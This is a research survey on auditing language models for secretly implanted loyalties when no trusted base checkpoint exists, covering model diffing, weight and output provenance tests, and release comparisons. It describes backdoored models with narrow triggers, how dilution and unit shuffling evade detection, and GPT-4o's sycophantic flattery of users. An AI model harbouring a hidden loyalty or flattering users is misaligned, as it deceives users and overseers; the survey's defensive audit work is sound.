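# Auditing AI models for implanted loyalties when no trusted base checkpoint is available

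## What auditors look for, and what they lose without a base checkpoint

Auditors of AI models look for properties that a model's developer has not declared or may not know about. One of these is an implanted loyalty: an undisclosed disposition, deliberately trained into a model, to advance the interests of one person, company or state. The most direct way to find out what training did to a model is to compare the model with a copy saved before that training began. For many models, auditors have no such copy or can't trust the one they have, so they must compare the model with something else.

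### Implanted loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without operators, auditors or users knowing. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short summary of the paper, states explicitly that someone must also have caused the loyalty intentionally.

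These conditions exclude some related problems. Emergent misalignment, in which a model picks up harmful goals, doesn't qualify because nobody intended it, and it usually has no particular beneficiary either. A loyalty that the developer writes into its published model specification doesn't qualify because it isn't secret, and Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with that kind. Auditors also need different evidence for different conditions. They can test a model's behaviour to show that it favours someone, and check published documents to see whether the developer disclosed this. They can't establish intention directly by measuring the model, because intention is a fact about people.

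Implanted loyalties vary in breadth of activation (when the loyalty operates) and breadth of action (what the model then does). Activation ranges from only when a trigger chosen by the attacker appears to all the time, with the model itself judging whether a situation matters to the principal. Action ranges from one act fixed in advance to whatever the model thinks will help. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes an intermediate case, a model that behaves normally on 99% of queries but leans towards Pyongyang's framing when a conversation touches the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions. A narrow trigger is hard to find because an auditor may never happen to set it off, while a broad loyalty gives the auditor more chances, though each instance can pass for ordinary judgement.

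Auditors have an advantage over people looking for misalignment in general because they can list suspects. The same essay counts roughly 25 high-priority principals, mostly senior officials and the heads of AI companies, and 500 to 2,000 if every technical insider with access to training is included. These numbers are one writer's guesses, but either list is short enough to test name by name. Knowing the name may still not be enough. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that detection improves when auditors know the principal but remains low.

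### How a language model is built

A language model predicts text one piece at a time. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which alters the numbers. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Some directions in the activations correspond to a recognisable concept or behaviour, such as cats or refusing a request, and researchers call these directions features. After the last layer, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score called a logit. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. A program then picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

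What the model computes at each step depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these weights, and a checkpoint is a copy of them saved at some point in the process.

Few developers describe the process in full. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does so for a family of models whose development was led by the Allen Institute for AI. In pretraining, the model learned to predict up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, much of it from the web. It was then trained on another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and on 50 to 100 billion more to accustom it to long documents. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet work well as an assistant.

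Post-training made it one. The Olmo team trained the model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers to set prompts. The base stages for the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, also went through pretraining and then substantial post-training, according to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*.

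### What a trusted base checkpoint controls for

In an audit, a base checkpoint is a saved copy of the suspect model's weights from before the training stage in question. It has the same architecture, tokenizer and pretraining as the suspect model, so any difference between them must come from the later training. The auditor can find that difference by comparing the two, which researchers call model diffing.

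Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use the simplest version. For a text x and a token v they compute

Δ(v, x) = ℓ′(v, x) − ℓ(v, x)

where ℓ is the logit in the base checkpoint and ℓ′ the logit in the fine-tuned model. They repeat this over about a thousand ordinary web texts, note at each position the hundred or so tokens that gained most, and count which tokens turn up most often. Suppose "chocolate" keeps gaining in passages that have nothing to do with food. Pretraining cannot be the reason, because both models share it. Something in the fine-tuning pushed the word up.

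The subtraction misses anything already present in the base checkpoint, including a loyalty planted in the pretraining data. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* offers some reassurance by arguing that the end of training is the most promising time for an attacker to act, because a loyalty planted earlier has to survive all the legitimate training that follows. The essay adds that frontier models are never quite finished, because developers keep updating them after release.

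### How readable the traces are

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave the best-known demonstration of the method in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They used 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known behaviour so that researchers can test audit methods on them. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give bad advice on medicine, money or extreme sports, six played a game in which they hid a word, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. None served a principal, so the results bear on implanted loyalties only by analogy.

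The procedure doesn't require knowledge of the fine-tuning data. Minder and colleagues ran each model and its predecessor on 10,000 samples of unrelated text, recorded the activations at a middle layer for the first five tokens, and averaged the differences. They translated this average into the tokens it most resembled, and between 20% and 80% of the top tokens related to the fine-tuning topic. They also added the average difference back into the model's activations while it generated text, a technique called steering. When they steered a model fine-tuned on false claims about baking and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began to write a manual about cakes.

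To test how much this helps an auditor, they gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent named the broad objective for 91% of the organisms with five chances to query the models. The best agent without the activation differences, which could only chat with the two models, did so for 39% with fifty chances. The relative gap was wider on details, where agents earned a high grade for 30% of organisms with the differences and 1% without them.

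In a side experiment, Minder and colleagues used the base model from before chat training as the reference, instead of the immediate predecessor, a finished chat model. The difference between the reference and the audited model then included all of the ordinary post-training as well as the implanted facts, but the agent did about as well as before. Auditors who lack the ideal reference can therefore still use a more distant ancestor, at least when the implant is this crude.

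The researchers warn that these implants were crude. Every document in a typical fine-tuning set shared one theme, and the models overfitted to it. When the researchers removed the difference direction from the activations, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data and, in two of three models, better on general text. Mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces sharply, even at one part in ten. At equal parts, the agents' average grade was no higher than 2 out of 5. The models that gave bad advice were an exception. Mixing weakened their traces too, but the agent still beat its chat-only counterpart. Ordinary chat tuning left few or no readable traces. A loyalty implanted among millions of normal training examples would probably look more like the diluted cases than the pure ones, so 91% is best read as an upper limit.

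Kocher and colleagues recover some of what auditors lose without a base checkpoint. Their logit method found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every level of dilution they tried, up to two parts unrelated text to one. They also ran it on a model that other researchers had given 52 false beliefs about what AI graders reward and then trained to conceal them. The method surfaced tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" for one about recipes and "Kotlin" for one about programming. An auditor who didn't already know the beliefs would see "chocolate" next to "aluminum" and "decimal" and have to guess what connects them. The choice of text also mattered, since a belief about Spanish-language answers surfaced only when the comparison ran on Spanish or multilingual text. A principal's name should be easier to interpret than "decimal", but if a loyalty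 has a narrow trigger, the name might never surface on ordinary web pages.

Other methods depend even more on the base checkpoint. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) scores how closely the change in weights from a trusted base to the suspect model resembles the changes from known harmful and harmless fine-tuning runs. The method never runs the model, and it can't compute the change in weights without the base.

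### When the checkpoint is missing

Outside auditors most often lack a base checkpoint because the developer keeps all its weights private. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026), which concerns audits of whether a model has forgotten certain training data, sorts auditors by their access into nested bands that fit this problem well. The outermost auditor sees only the released model's outputs or losses. The next also has the earlier checkpoint and can measure what changed. The innermost sees the weights and everything computed from them. A member of the public who audits a closed model is in the outermost band, whatever checkpoints the developer keeps.

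Open weights do not guarantee access to a base checkpoint, because a developer can publish only the finished model. Ettinger and colleagues released every intermediate checkpoint of Olmo 3 along with the data, but they point out that Qwen 3 32B, a comparable open-weight model, has no released base model. If a developer trained its model from scratch rather than building on someone else's, outsiders cannot get an ancestor from a third party either. And if the pretraining itself is suspect, the only checkpoint that predates all of it is the model's random initial weights, from which an auditor learns nothing.

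In the remaining case, a checkpoint exists but the party under suspicion supplies it. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) tested an audit for detecting open models stripped of their tendency to refuse harmful requests. Across 57 stripped models and 37 harmlessly modified ones, the audit, given a trusted reference, scored a randomly chosen stripped model above a randomly chosen harmless one about 95% of the time. It also tolerated an honest mistake, such as using the pretrained base when the chat version was the true parent, but not a dishonest reference. If the supplied "original" already contains the alteration, the difference between the two models shrinks, and if it is the suspect model under another name, the difference is zero.

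Hurtado concludes that trust has to rest on a checkpoint fingerprint signed by the publisher, or on hardware that attests to the model's history. That works when a stranger has tampered with a reputable company's model, but less well for implanted loyalties, because the publisher may be the suspect and a signature proves only which file the publisher issued. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists insiders with direct access to training infrastructure and data among its threat actors, and such a person might also be able to alter the stored copies of the model.

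### The fallback references

Auditors in these situations use a fallback reference, which is either another model or the same model under another condition. Their access determines how they can use it. Auditors with a model's weights can compute its activations and logits, and those with its logits can produce its outputs, but they can't recover weights from activations or logits, or logits from outputs.

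| Fallback reference | Access needed | What the comparison no longer holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A suspected ancestor | Weights of both models | Possibly everything, since the kinship is itself in doubt |
| The same developer's earlier release | Plain outputs; logits or weights for finer work | Every change made between the releases |
| Another developer's model | Plain outputs to compare behaviour; weights of both to compare activations | Training data, architecture and usually the tokenizer |
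| The same model under different instructions, or with another name in the prompt | Plain outputs | The prompt; the weights stay the same, so nothing isolates the effect of training |

An earlier release is often the closest substitute for a base checkpoint. Developers tend to reuse components such as tokenizers. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes the tokenizer of its open-weight models as a superset of the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini. Δ(v, x) can be computed only if token v exists in both models. Kocher and colleagues say their method requires a shared vocabulary, though they think a procedure for matching tokens might relax this requirement.

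The case for using another developer's model rests on an argument in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*. A model has a secret loyalty only if a particular principal managed to install it, and one principal is unlikely to have got into every laboratory. If Anthropic's model secretly served a particular person, OpenAI's probably would not, and the two models could check each other's work. The essay concedes that the argument fails if one actor compromises all the leading companies, or if one company gets so far ahead that it has no peers. Its writer thinks the second is more likely than not.

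The argument is also incomplete, because it gives a reason to expect that a loyalty will produce a difference between models, but no reason to expect that a given difference comes from a loyalty. Models from separate developers differ in many ways that nobody planned. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), which compares such models through a shared dictionary of features, accordingly calls its method a first step that needs rigorous validation.

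The check in the last row of the table needs the least access and suits the short list of principals. An auditor can give a model the same request twice, once about the suspected principal and once about a matched control, a similar person or company with no suspected tie to the model. A consistent gap between the responses shows that the model treats the two differently, but not whether someone trained it to do so deliberately or it picked up the difference from what people write about them.

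Suppose a model defends a certain company more warmly than the reference model does. With a trusted base checkpoint as the reference, the auditor could trace the change to one stage of training and ask to see that stage's data. If the auditor has to fall back on another developer's model, the same warmth could come from web pages that only one of the two developers collected, from the preferences of the people who rated the model's answers, or from an instruction someone gave in secret. The measured gap might be identical in all three cases, so the auditor would need other evidence that someone intended it.

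## Pangu and Qwen: testing whether a model was really trained from scratch

When a developer says it trained a model from scratch, an auditor should test the claim before settling for a weaker comparison. If the developer started from someone else's open model, that model is the missing base checkpoint, or something close to it. Documentation rarely settles the question. Hugging Face and similar model-sharing sites let developers name a parent model, but *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that naming one is optional and nobody verifies the answer.

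### The accusation against Huawei

On 30 June 2025, the Chinese technology company Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model. Within days, a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub alleged that Huawei had built it from Qwen 2.5 14B, an open model from Alibaba. The paper lists six authors from an "Honest AGI Community", but zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the news site TMTPost, describes a single unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

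Qwen 2.5 14B is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its weights to process every token. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture of experts, whose layers contain many alternative sub-networks, only some of which run for each token. Developers can turn a dense model into a mixture of experts by starting from its weights and training further, a process called upcycling. HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had done this.

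Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, based the charge on attention, the part of each layer that lets a model draw on earlier tokens. Attention uses four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output. For each matrix in each layer, they computed the standard deviation of the weights, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. These values form four curves per model, running from the first layer to the last. They rescaled every curve to the same mean and variance, stretched the shorter curve if two models had different numbers of layers, and correlated the matching curves. For Pangu and Qwen 2.5 14B, the correlations were 0.867 (query), 0.928 (key), 0.939 (value) and 0.973 (output), which average 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

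On 5 July, Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied having built the model by further training another company's model, as The Star reported in *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The Decoder reports that the lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend hardware, and that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

HonestAGI had also found a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code. Huawei said it had drawn on other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice doesn't contradict Huawei's denial, because a developer can reuse the code that runs a model without reusing the model's weights.

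### Why the correlation doesn't settle it

The 0.927 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Each curve has one point per layer, so a few dozen points summarise billions of weights, and any two curves that rise steadily with depth will correlate. Pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9, not far below Pangu's score. Yoon and colleagues calculated p-values. For a correlation, a p-value is usually the probability of getting one at least this strong if the two curves are unrelated. But models trained separately can also have related curves, so a low p-value of this kind doesn't show that one model came from the other.

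Other raw similarity scores have misled people in the same way. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) finds that CKA, a popular measure of how similar two models' activations are, can reach 0.976 out of 1 for unrelated activations when the sample is small. A corrected formula removes that bias. The 0.927 similarity score does not mean there is a 93% chance of copying.

HonestAGI's measure still has some value. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) reports that it reached 99.6% accuracy on LeaFBench, a benchmark for telling related models from unrelated ones. Zhang and Goldstein object that such methods mostly produce a similarity score, so someone has to choose the cut-off by looking at known cases. The dispute remains unsettled, and the February 2026 version of their paper still lists Pangu Pro MoE under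 "models of unclear origin".

### An exact test on the weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the hypothesis that two models started from independent random weights. Developers set a new model's weights to random numbers before pretraining. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that these initial weights leave a signature that survives training, and that models with different initial weights don't end up with the same signature even when trained on the same data in the same order.

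The test relies on a symmetry in the MLP, a block in each layer that turns its input into several thousand intermediate numbers, called hidden units, and combines them into an output. The units can be put in any order without changing what the model computes, as long as the weights leading into and out of each unit move with it. Random initialisation doesn't favour any order, and standard training algorithms update every unit by the same rule. If the units had started in a different order, training would have produced the same model with its units in that order. A shuffled copy is therefore just as likely an outcome of training as the original.

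This gives the auditor a free supply of simulated training runs. To compare models A and B, the auditor

1. measures how similar A's weights are to B's, position by position;
2. shuffles A's hidden units at random and measures again, T times in all;
3. counts the shuffled copies that are at least as similar to B as the original A is.

Leaving ties aside, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of such copies) / (T + 1)

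If A and B are independent, nothing in B depends on the order of A's units, so the original is equally likely to have any rank. If B descends from A, unit 5 in B still resembles unit 5 in A, and shuffling destroys the resemblance. The original then ranks above every shuffled copy, and with 99 shuffles the p-value is 0.01.

Getting a much smaller p-value this way would take a great many shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also devised a shortcut. They pair each hidden unit in A with a similar unit in B, one to one, so that the total similarity is as high as possible. They then check whether the pairing follows the original order. If a layer has h units, and π(i) is the position in B of the unit paired with unit i in A, the rank correlation is

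r = 1 − 6 Σ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

For independent models, the pairing is a random ordering and r is near 0, while r is near 1 for a parent and a lightly modified child. A standard formula converts r into a p-value for each layer, and Fisher's method combines these p-values into one.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the architecture of Meta's open model Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 share an ancestor. The shortcut detected all 69, with p-values too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, was built from Llama 2 and trained on another 750 billion tokens. The auditor sets the false-positive rate by choosing the p-value threshold. A threshold of 0.001 will flag about one independent pair in a thousand, whatever data the models were trained on.

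That guarantee holds only if the auditor has the weights of both models and the models share an architecture. The training of at least one model must also have treated all its hidden units alike, but the auditor need not assume anything about how the other developer behaved. A developer can hide that its model descends from another by shuffling the hidden units after training, but shuffling can't make unrelated models look related.

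Pangu and Qwen 2.5 14B have different architectures, so the exact test doesn't apply to them. Zhu and colleagues designed a more robust version for such cases. In many models, each hidden unit multiplies two values, a "gate" and an "up" value. The test matches the units of two models by their gate values, matches them again by their up values, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Shuffling a model's units moves both values together, so it doesn't affect the agreement. The resulting p-values aren't proven valid, but across 141 pairs of independent models they were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be, and for all 69 pairs of related models they were practically zero. The test still detected related models after an MLP block was retrained from scratch. It also showed which layers Meta had kept when it cut Llama 3.1 8B down to make Llama 3.2 3B.

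### A test on outputs alone

If the suspect model is closed, the auditor can only send it prompts. Comparing its outputs directly with those of a possible parent model doesn't work well. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama 2, differs more from Llama 2 in its outputs than two independently trained models do.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, therefore measure agreement against a baseline. They choose control models that resemble the candidate parent in purpose and ability but are clearly not ancestors of the suspect. They send all the models the same random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation, and record the next token each model gives. The agreement between the suspect and the candidate is

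μ = (prompts on which both give the same token) / (all prompts)

They calculate the same share for the suspect and each control. A z-test, a standard comparison of two proportions, then shows whether the candidate's lead over each control is larger than chance would explain. The verdict is positive only if the candidate beats every control. Running many tests makes a false positive more likely, so they tighten the thresholds with the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which holds the overall risk of one to 5%. Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 34% of prompts and with the best control on 30%. That lead is significant with 3,000 prompts (z is about 3.3) but not with 300 (z is about 1.05).

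On two benchmarks with more than 600 models in total, the test found 80% to 90% of the true parent–child pairs, and 90% to 95% of its positive verdicts were correct. In those trials, the test had to pick the parent from a list. When the researchers named one candidate in advance, as an auditor who suspected a particular parent would, nearly every positive verdict was correct. None of the models had more than 4 billion weights, so these rates may not hold for larger models.

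The 5% limit accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts. Two unrelated models can also agree unusually often because they learned from similar data or do the same specialised job. Adding prompts lowered the proportion of correct verdicts, because the test then picked up fainter similarities, which less often came from shared ancestry. Poor controls are a bigger problem. With four controls picked at random, only 55% of positive verdicts were correct on the benchmark of general-purpose models, and under 10% on the more varied one. An auditor comparing Pangu with Qwen should include other models that are strong in Chinese as controls. Otherwise, the auditor could mistake shared fluency in Chinese for shared ancestry.

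### Newer tests

Several newer methods handle models that differ in shape or vocabulary. Pangu's tokenizer differs from Qwen's, and Yoon and colleagues could only guess that Huawei had given random starting values to the tokens Qwen lacked. Zhang and Goldstein use only the tokens that both vocabularies contain, and compare their embeddings, the lists of numbers each model uses to represent them. They find the rotation that best lines up the two sets of embeddings and calculate a p-value from it. Related models need almost no rotation, apart from a possible reordering, while unrelated models give a random one. To check the method, they discarded the embeddings of a small Qwen model and retrained the model with another tokenizer. The test detected nothing after 1.6 billion tokens of retraining, but after 3.3 billion the p-value was 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰.

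*Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) computes a distance between models' weights that works across architectures and tokenizers. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs, it detected 82 of 83 known parent–child pairs, while PhyloLM, which compares models' outputs, detected about 66%. It missed the link between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta made by cutting down the 8B model and then training the result on a larger model's outputs. The robust test by Zhu and colleagues did link those two. Long further training also makes related models harder to distinguish from unrelated ones. Ritch's distance runs from 0 to about 1.57, the value for unrelated models, and nine pairs separated by continued pretraining had a median of 1.44.

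For closed suspect models, *Stemma* (2026) describes a test that needs logits from the candidate parent but only text from the suspect. Output tests may still fail to identify the exact parent. *TokenPrint* (2026) reports a trial on five models whose true base was known. Among 33 candidates, the true base ranked first once and second four times, each time behind a relative from the same developer. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gives exact p-values from outputs, but its test requires the candidate parent's training data, which many developers won't disclose.

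### Using the answer in an audit

If one of these tests identifies an open ancestor, the auditor can download it and look for what changed. The ancestor has to be free of the loyalty. Qwen 2.5 could help expose a preference for Huawei that Huawei had added, but it would be a poor reference for a loyalty to the Chinese state, since Alibaba operates under the same government. A small implant would also be hard to find among everything else Pangu Pro MoE learned from the 13 trillion tokens Huawei reports training it on.

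The auditor also needs to compare the suspect with the right relative. Zhu and colleagues' test can't distinguish a parent from a sibling, and comparing the suspect with a sibling mixes in whatever the sibling learned on its own. Weight distances can help identify the parent. Ritch found eight models on Hugging Face that listed the chat version of Qwen3 1.7B as their parent. They were at a distance of 0.287 from the chat version but within 0.004 of the base version, so the label was probably wrong. An auditor who relied on that label would have mistaken the absence of Alibaba's chat training for a change the uploader made.

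If a company hides that it built its model from another one, it has given a false account of the training, which is a reason to check its other statements. This isn't evidence of an implanted loyalty, since the company might have hidden the earlier model to avoid a licence condition or to make its engineering look better.

A negative result applies only to the candidate ancestors the auditor tried, and the real ancestor may be an unreleased model. The developer may also have disguised the weights or outputs. Neither Ritch nor Nikolić and colleagues tested their methods against someone trying to evade them.

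A model trained from fresh random weights may still be distilled, meaning that it was trained on text another model wrote. Zhu and colleagues count such a student as independent of its teacher, which is correct by their definition, but the student may share the teacher's biases. In Ritch's data, the weights of students and teachers were as far apart as those of unrelated models. Their outputs were closer than those of models from different developers, with a median PhyloLM distance of 0.99 against 1.16. But the students' base models were even closer to the teachers, at 0.80. These medians are rough because there were only seven such pairs, but they are not evidence that similar outputs can prove distillation. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a more direct check, which works only if the teacher's developer marked its outputs beforehand.

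## Successive releases: using a developer's earlier model as the reference

If an auditor can't find an open ancestor, the closest available relative is usually the developer's previous release. Companies that keep their weights private still replace their models often, and customers may be able to query both the old and new models for a while. An OpenAI update from April 2025 illustrates what this comparison can show, although it involved no implanted loyalty.

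### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people then used each week. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had convinced the company that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

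The problem arose in post-training, where OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

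OpenAI had an excellent reference model, the previous version, and compared the new model with it. It gave the new model to a small number of users and measured their reactions, which seemed positive. Its other evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The company missed the change because none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy.

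Outsiders had less information. The release note, which BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated* quotes, mentioned only "subtle changes" to the way GPT-4o responds. Someone who had saved the old version's answers to a fixed set of prompts could have given the new version the same prompts and counted how often each praised a bad plan. The comparison would have shown that the model had changed, roughly when, and by how much, but not which part of the training was responsible or whether anyone had intended the result.

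Comparing system prompts misled outsiders. Willison (2025), a software developer, published the prompt from the sycophantic period beside its replacement. The first told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and the second told it to avoid flattery. OpenAI later said the vibe instruction had not caused the sycophancy, though the comparison suggested it had. Other observers reported that the instruction had been in the prompt for much longer. Both of Willison's prompts dated from after the update, and a prompt from before it would have let him rule the instruction out.

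Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour contradicted the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. If the model had started praising a particular company instead of its users, an auditor might have taken that contradiction and the vague release note as signs of a hidden implant. Both were present in this case, although OpenAI says the behaviour resulted from a mistake.

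### Finding differences nobody thought to measure

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of finding unexpected differences between models from their answers alone. They call this API-only model diffing, after the interface that customers' programs use to query a closed model. They gave both models 1,000 real user prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and got one answer per prompt from each.

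The first method uses another language model to interpret the answers:

1. The language model reads each pair of answers and lists the differences.
2. A program groups similar differences into clusters.
3. The language model summarises each cluster as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives shorter answers".
4. The program assigns the hypothesis to whichever model most of the differences point to, and drops the cluster if that majority is below 65%.

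The second method feeds both models' answers to a third model, the reader. It then uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations down into features, on the reader's activations and selects the features that appear more often for one model's answers than for the other's. Because the activations come from the reader, the method doesn't need access to the internals of the models being compared.

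Kempf and colleagues scored the hypotheses on five measures. Acceptance is the share of hypotheses that an AI judge confirms on the answers that produced them. For the next two measures, the judge looks at answers to 500 new prompts. It sees the two answers in random order, without knowing which model the hypothesis names, and decides which fits the hypothesis better, or that neither does. Then

frequency = (pairs where the judge picks either answer) / (all pairs)

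accuracy = (pairs where it picks the predicted model's answer) / (pairs where it picks either)

Finally, three language models rate each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for interestingness and for abstraction. A hypothesis about punctuation scores low on abstraction, and one about attitudes or reasoning scores high.

Researchers previously combined frequency and accuracy into one score, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). This score is 0.1 both for a behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs and always identifies the right model, and for one that appears in every pair and identifies the right model 55% of the time. An auditor looking for a loyalty would care much more about the first behaviour, so it helps to keep the two measures separate.

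Kempf and colleagues compared three pairs of models. Two consisted of an open model and a copy with a planted behaviour, and the third of two successive releases from Google. These are some of the hypotheses that the first method produced:

| Models compared | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency | Interest | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B and a copy trained on risky financial advice | The copy gives unethical or dangerous advice | 100% | 3.4% | 2.67 | 5.0 |
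| | The copy gives shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% | 1.67 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B and a copy trained to assume the user is a woman | The copy gives shorter answers | 97.3% | 83.0% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| | The copy states made-up information with confidence | 72.0% | 26.5% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stable release and September 2025 preview | The preview uses tables | 96.5% | 11.4% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
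| | The stable release prefers continuous narrative | 84.6% | 15.6% | 1.33 | 4.33 |

Both methods found the harmful advice, although the first method's hypothesis applied to only 17 of the 500 test pairs. The two methods were about equally accurate overall, but the first usually had higher acceptance and described behaviour more abstractly. For example, the first method reported that the Gemini preview used tables, while the second reported more pipe and hyphen characters.

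The Gemini pair is closest to what an auditor of a closed model would face. Kempf and colleagues checked the hypotheses by counting, and found that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9% and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. Nobody had documented these changes before. But average accuracy was 63% for the first method and 72% for the second, compared with more than 87% on the planted pairs. The raters also gave the hypothesis about tables the lowest possible score for interest.

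Neither method detected that the Gemma copy assumed its user was a woman. The copy had been trained successfully and did make the assumption when someone asked what to wear to a wedding, but WildChat users seldom ask such questions. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing the assumption, and even on those it appeared in fewer than 7% of either model's answers, with no significant difference between the two. A larger test on 513 suitable prompts found no difference either. A loyalty that operates only when someone mentions a certain company could go undetected for the same reason. Kempf and colleagues suggest choosing prompts to suit the suspected behaviour, and they don't think the methods are well enough tested to serve as audits on their own.

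### Agents that write their own prompts

In 2026 Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team built a "diffing agent" to try to get around the limits of a fixed set of prompts. The agent is a language model that questions two others and decides what to ask next. It starts from a seed prompt, has ten turns, and can request up to five answers at a time from each model. The team instructed it to assume that the models were identical until it had strong evidence that they differed. When they were identical, it seldom reported a difference.

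To test the agent, the team made models follow odd rules under certain conditions, such as avoiding the letter "e" when the prompt contained quotation marks. The agent identified the odd behaviours more reliably than their triggers. In one test, a model changed how far it indented Python code whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent noticed the new indentation but didn't connect it to animals.

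In the same test, an agent that could question both the altered model and a reference model did better than a nearly identical agent that could question only the altered model, on almost every combination of subtle behaviour and trigger. The agent without the reference reported that the altered model kept naming dogs and cats "Barnaby" in its stories. This may well have been true, but an agent with only one model has no way to tell a planted quirk from an ordinary one.

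The agent still missed the planted behaviour in the same Gemma model on which Kempf and colleagues had failed. It reported instead that the copy wrote shorter, plainer answers and no longer mentioned being an AI when it discussed safety-critical matters. The team blames the model organism rather than the agent. It says the training had slightly "lobotomized" the model, and that these side effects were more conspicuous than the planted assumption about gender.

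That verdict on the experiment is reasonable, but it doesn't help auditors much. Two commercial releases are likely to differ in more ways than Gemma and its copy, so comparing them will also turn up conspicuous side effects. Auditors looking for a loyalty can at least write prompts about each suspected principal, just as an agent told to look for assumptions about gender would probably have asked about the wedding.

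### Diff Mining with an earlier release

Comparing logits can reveal changes too small to alter the text a model writes. Kocher and colleagues' Diff Mining works with Δ(v, x), the fine-tuned model's logit for token v after text x minus the base model's. If S(n, t) is the list of the K tokens with the largest Δ after the first t tokens of the nth sample text, a token's score is

s(v) = number of positions (n, t) for which v is in S(n, t)

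The K tokens with the highest scores at each position form a list. Kocher and colleagues recommend 1,000 texts, 30 positions in each and K = 100, which gives 30,000 lists. If training had raised tokens at random, each token in a vocabulary of 100,000 would appear in about 0.1% of the lists. In the model with 52 planted beliefs about AI graders, "Kotlin" appeared in 14.9%, "chocolate" in 12.5% and "AI" in 60.6%. Ordinary words like "for" also reached 7% or 8%, so the auditor has to pick out the meaningful tokens.

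The method found tokens tied to at least a third of the beliefs this way, but under favourable conditions. The researchers had trained the suspect model from the reference model, both models had the same tokenizer, and the full logits were available. An earlier release meets only some of these conditions.

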